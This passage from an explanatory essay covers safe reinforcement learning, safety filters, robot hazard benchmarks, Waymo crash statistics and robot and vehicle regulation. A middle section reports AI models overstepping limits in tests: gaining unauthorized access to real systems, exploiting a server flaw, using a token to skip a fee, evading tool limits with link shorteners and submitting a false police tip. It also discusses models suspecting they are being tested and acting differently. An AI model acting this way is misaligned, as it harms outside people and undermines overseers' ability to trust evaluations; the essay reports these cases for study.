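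Researchers have since improved these methods and made the tests stricter. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared algorithms on a successor, Safety Gymnasium, with the cost limit set to zero. *HASARD* (2025), a set of tests for agents that work from images, found that continually changing the multiplier makes the cost fluctuate around the limit. A method that adjusts the multiplier more smoothly met the limits consistently and usually earned more reward.

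The best hardware results come from policies that explored in simulation. By penalizing disagreement between simulators, As and colleagues kept a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car within their safety limits. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both real robots. The Go1 performed its task about as well with the penalty as without it, and the car did better because driving more cautiously kept it from overshooting the target.

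The Go1 completed all its trials with the penalty and never fell. With a competing method designed for safety, it completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. Each policy had ten trials. If five policies were tested with the penalty, as the experimental setup suggests, the robot went 50 trials without a fall, but the true fall rate could still be as high as about 6%.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) address the weakness of averages by limiting the probability of an accident instead. Each update is as close as possible to the change that would most improve the return, while keeping the estimated risk under control. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays close to the limit throughout training. Policies trained this way in simulation ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and steered a small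 drone between waypoints without collisions, although the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Under the theorem's formula, estimating the chance of a collision to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 120,000 episodes per update, and more for a policy with many weights. Running that many episodes is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real drone.

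### Filters and limits while the robot runs

Engineers can also check each action just before the robot carries it out. A safety filter passes safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. One type uses a control barrier function h(s), which is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

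If h is the distance to a person and α is 0.1, the robot may move closer by at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step. It can move up to 5 centimeters closer when it is 50 centimeters away, but only 1 centimeter closer when it is 10 centimeters away.

The filter has to predict the next state, so it needs a model of the machine. Suppose an arm is moving toward a person at 1 meter per second and, according to the model, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, which would stop it within 10 centimeters. If a heavy load halves its braking power, it needs 20 centimeters, and a delay of 50 milliseconds adds another 5. A filter that starts braking 10 centimeters from the person would then let the arm hit them. A filter with the same errors as the simulator may therefore fail in the same situations as the policy.

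When the model is right, a filter can also help during learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with a filter, or "shield", learned two simple tasks much faster than CPO. PPO with a multiplier failed to settle on a good policy on either task. But Mestres and colleagues note that filters don't directly find the best policy within the safety limits.

Simple caps on speed and force need less modeling. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter under any policy. But a slow arm can still hurt someone if it is holding a knife, and a force cap is only as accurate as the robot's force estimate. An emergency stop can cause an accident if a walking robot is mid-step. Engineers should also include the caps in the simulator, or the policy will learn to rely on movements that the real robot blocks.

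### Does simulation make learning safe?

Exploration in simulation causes no physical harm, so constraint violations during training matter much less there. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. This has only partly happened. Legged robots still do most of their learning in simulation, while some robot arms now practice on real hardware with a person standing by.

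Even when training harms nothing, the finished policy can fail on a real robot. The Go1's policy stayed within a limit in simulation but broke it on the real robot, and the real arm opened the wrong drawer more often because of its training.

Constraints do not fully solve this, because people still have to define the costs. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a badly designed cost may just move the problem from the reward to the constraint. They reply that a rule such as not hitting people applies to almost any task, so designers can reuse it and improve it over time. This is a good reason to keep costs separate from rewards. But the simulator still has to contain people who move realistically. A robot that never hits simulated people may still hit a real child who runs in front of it, because most simulated people follow fixed patterns or react in simple ways, according to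 Aljalbout and colleagues.

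## Agents with real controls: safety tests, field records and rules

A robot can't avoid harming people unless it recognizes danger, including dangers its designers didn't write into a cost function. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues ask whether general-purpose models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a robot shouldn't hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, comes from Google DeepMind and Princeton University.

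### Recognizing physical danger

The researchers started with descriptions of real injuries and operating limits such as a robot's maximum load. They used image and video generators to turn these into scenes, some of which become dangerous as they play. A model then has to identify the risk and decide when to step in. A warning about a wet floor, for example, has to come before somebody slips.

An earlier version of ASIMOV also used hospital injury reports. In that 2025 study, the best model, given a written set of safety rules, matched human judgments 84.3% of the time. About one answer in six was wrong, though the questions concentrated on risky situations, which are a small part of a robot's normal operation.

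On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark along with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. One of these models reasons about the scene, and another, a vision-language-action model (VLA), produces the movements. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls from the VLA, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. These tasks are closer to what a working robot has to do than answering questions about a video.

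All of these tests measure judgment, and a robot also has to act on its judgment in time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a test on hardware, in which the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. How useful this is depends on the delay. Safety engineers calculate the distance at which a robot has to start reacting roughly as

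S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, and d the distance it travels while braking. Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 meters per second while the arm moves toward the person at 1 meter per second. The arm needs 0.2 seconds and 10 centimeters to stop.

| Reaction time | Distance at which the arm must start to react |
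| --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.7 meters |
| 1 second | 3.0 meters |
| 3 seconds | 8.2 meters |

The models in Anthropic's robot tests took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce a command. A model that slow would have to stop the arm whenever somebody came within about eight meters, which would make it unusable in most shared workplaces.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers call equipment "safety-rated" when its rate of dangerous failures is known and very low. A common level for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers usually calculate the rate from tested components, duplicated circuits and self-checks. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because its errors don't come from parts that wear out.

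Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss one hazard in a million. But safeguards often share a weakness. If the reasoning model and the person detector use the same camera, glare can cause both to fail.

### Tests that reached the real world

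Universe's agents practiced booking flights on recorded copies of websites, so a wrong click could not buy a ticket. Some tests of newer agents lacked this safeguard, in several cases by mistake.

In cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner built for Anthropic, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

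The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth because the search left out the set of transcripts that contained it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed even a possible sign of internet access.

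The models' false belief that nothing was real can't fully explain why they attacked real systems. When Anthropic edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models also kept to the exercises they were given, didn't hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

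The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident without a misconfiguration. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as a real attacker would have, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate doesn't apply to models the public can use, because AISI tested this one without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

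AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1, it was able to resume most of its testing.

### A false tip to the police

These cases came from hacking exercises, but more ordinary web tasks also went wrong. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behavior in such tasks: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

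In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

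Its instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, and designers who write a reward or a safety cost have the same problem.

The tip did little damage. Police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic did not discover the submission until September 28, 72 days after it was made, and told the police in October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent those weeks looking into an invented witness.

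In other cases the models seemed to try harder to get around obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. But it describes the police tip as example content that the model produced without intending to mislead anybody.

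The disclosures prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and it is changing how it trains its models. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its own tests. Such testing is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block the next incident, because Anthropic already knew these cases. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

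### Models that suspect a test

Disconnecting a test from the internet protects outsiders but can make the test easier for the model to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can also reveal a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it could do something else.

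Suppose a model behaves safely in all 1,000 tests but suspects in 960 of them that it is being tested. If all 1,000 results reflect ordinary use, its rate of unsafe behavior is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model acts differently when it suspects a test, only the other 40 results are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to about 7%.

The true limit could be higher still, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gives such unstated suspicion as a reason for not reporting full results from tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often stated that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it suspected this in the remaining cases too, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model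 would do in a real emergency.

Even if a model suspects that it is being tested, the suspicion may not affect its behavior. Any effect could also go either way. A model trying to pass an alignment test may behave better than usual, while one that treats the company it is attacking as simulated may do things it would otherwise refuse. A researcher who knows only that the model suspected a test can't tell whether the result understates or overstates the danger.

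Small robot policies can't reason about tests, but Wei and colleagues found that some can tell simulated images from real ones. A general-purpose model controlling a robot could do both.

### How many miles are enough?

Records from real use avoid this problem, but serious accidents are rare, so it takes a very long time to measure how often they happen. If a car causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without causing any is

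P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 million miles requires this chance to be at most 5% for a car exactly at that limit. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, λm must be at least about 3, so m must be at least about 300 million miles. The limit is realistic because US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven.

In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation with a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

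Even a good car may not pass, because any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 million |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A car whose death rate is half the limit still has a 78% chance of causing at least one death in its first 300 million miles. Its maker would need to plan for about 1.9 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that the rate is below the limit. If the maker substantially changes the software during testing, it is debatable how many of the earlier miles still count.

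### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are far more common, so a company can learn about them sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the most useful record. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The baseline was the crash rate of human drivers in the same cities, calculated from police reports and adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

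The baseline for injuries includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, which US officials put at 32% of all injury crashes. Critics often object to this adjustment, but it is reasonable because Waymo has to report its own crashes. Without it, the reduction in pedestrian injuries would only fall from 92% to about 88%.

A stronger objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many drivers have old cars without automatic braking. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers in new cars would show a smaller advantage. The study also covered mostly ordinary streets in sunny cities, so it provides little evidence about freeways or snow. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but this is less of a concern than it might seem because the company's crash reports are public and others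 can repeat the calculation.

The study covers too few miles to compare death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not show a lower rate.

A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after the company had updated its software. Nobody was hurt, so the cases didn't affect the injury figures, but the cars could have hit a child crossing the road. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

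In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. The figure of 14 comes from a model of how people react, so even this record of a real crash relies partly on simulation.

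### Generated traffic

Waymo also uses simulation to look for dangers its cars have not encountered. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, the learned world model in which SIMA 2 practiced. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to generate laser-scanner data as well as camera images, since its cars use both. Engineers can change the weather, the street layout or other vehicles' behavior, and can generate events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

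In principle, a simulator like this can make the 300 million miles unnecessary. The accident rate is a sum over kinds of situation,

rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where f is how often a situation occurs per mile and p is the chance that it ends in an accident. Suppose that a child runs in front of the car once in 100,000 miles. To keep deaths from this cause below 1 in 100 million miles, the car must cause a death in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. It can show this in 3,000 simulated encounters without a death, which a computer can run in a short time.

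The method works only if both numbers are right. The frequency f must come from real roads, because a generator can produce something rare, like an elephant, as easily as something common, like a bicycle. The probability p is accurate only if the simulated child moves like a real one and the simulated brakes and sensors behave like the car's. The sum also leaves out every situation that nobody thought to generate. The simulator is therefore better at finding failures than at proving they are rare.

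### Factory trials and accidents

Robots with learned policies have much shorter records than Waymo's cars. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is a high rate for a general-purpose system in a working factory, but at one part a minute it would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, each of which someone would have to deal with.

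The success rate also doesn't measure the risk to people. A robot could drop one part in 25 and never touch anyone, or pack every part correctly and still, once a year, hit a worker who leans in at the wrong moment. Measuring the risk of injury requires hours of operation near people.

Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation at a BMW plant in South Carolina. If nobody was hurt in that time, the true injury rate could still be as high as one every 420 hours, at the 95% confidence level. The rate may well have been far lower, particularly if people stayed out of the robots' reach, but 1,250 hours is too short a record to establish that.

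Official accident records don't help much, because they generally classify accidents by type of machine and injury, not by whether the controller was learned, but a few individual cases are informative. In 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid belonging to REK, a company that stages robot fights, thrashed violently while hanging from a support. REK's founder, Cix Liv, blamed the team for running a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. That explanation is plausible, because a policy that learned to balance by pushing against the floor gets no response in the air and may keep commanding larger movements.

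A lawsuit against Figure raises similar concerns. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, alleged in November 2025 that the company had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show how often the robots hurt people.

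In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Investigators found that it then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it. The accident gave car makers a good reason to simulate this situation, which few people would have thought to include before.

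### Rules for robots in workplaces

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, is set to apply from January 20, 2027. If a machine learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes close, an independent body must assess it before sale. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

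The regulation also requires that machines with such control systems stay within a defined task and range of movement, and that people can correct them at any time. These requirements are easiest to meet with limits outside the learned policy, such as a conventional controller that cuts the power when the machine reaches the edge of a marked area.

It is debatable which learned controllers count as self-evolving. A policy whose weights are frozen before sale doesn't change in the usual sense, but AdA and GPT-6 Astra can both improve from one attempt to the next with frozen weights, by using a record of earlier attempts. Treating such a system as fixed just because nobody updates its weights would make little sense.

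A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by using the learned policy only to move the arm and a separate, simple certified system with its own sensors to stop it. The neural network then performs no safety function, so its unknown error rate matters less. The certified system resembles the action filters described earlier and has the same limits. It can stop an arm that comes too close to somebody, but it won't detect that the arm is about to hand a child hot coffee.

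International standards take a similar approach. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in February 2025, its first major overhaul in fourteen years, according to the essay *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*. The US adopted it that September as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The revision absorbed most of an earlier specification for robots that work beside people, including rules on limiting force and keeping a safe distance. That specification limited the force to 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface and 65 newtons for the face, whatever software controlled the robot.

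The revised standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because it treats collaboration as a property of the application, not the machine. The same arm can be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife. This approach is sensible, but it is harder to apply to robots controlled by general-purpose models. An engineer can assess the risks of packing car parts, but a worker can give one of these robots a different job with one spoken sentence. Either the assessment has to cover everything the robot might be asked to do, or something has to restrict the robot to the assessed tasks.

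The usual emergency response is to cut power to the motors, which stops an ordinary robot arm but makes a humanoid fall over. In 2025 an international group began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. A safe stop for these robots may mean sitting down or holding a stable pose, and the controller has to keep working throughout. If that controller is a learned policy, engineers can't easily keep it out of the safety function.

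### Rules for roads

Road rules generally cover how a vehicle behaves and how its maker manages risk, without requiring a particular kind of software. Under the US federal rules in force at the start of 2026, manufacturers certified their own vehicles as meeting standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. No federal test covered the driving software's decisions. Companies had to report certain crashes, and regulators could investigate defects and require recalls, so most federal oversight happened after the cars were on the road. Some states, including California, also required permits.

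Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be approved before deployment. They must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit, through driving alone, would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years. The rules therefore also accept simulation, track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and they require the manufacturer to show that its simulator is valid for the purpose.
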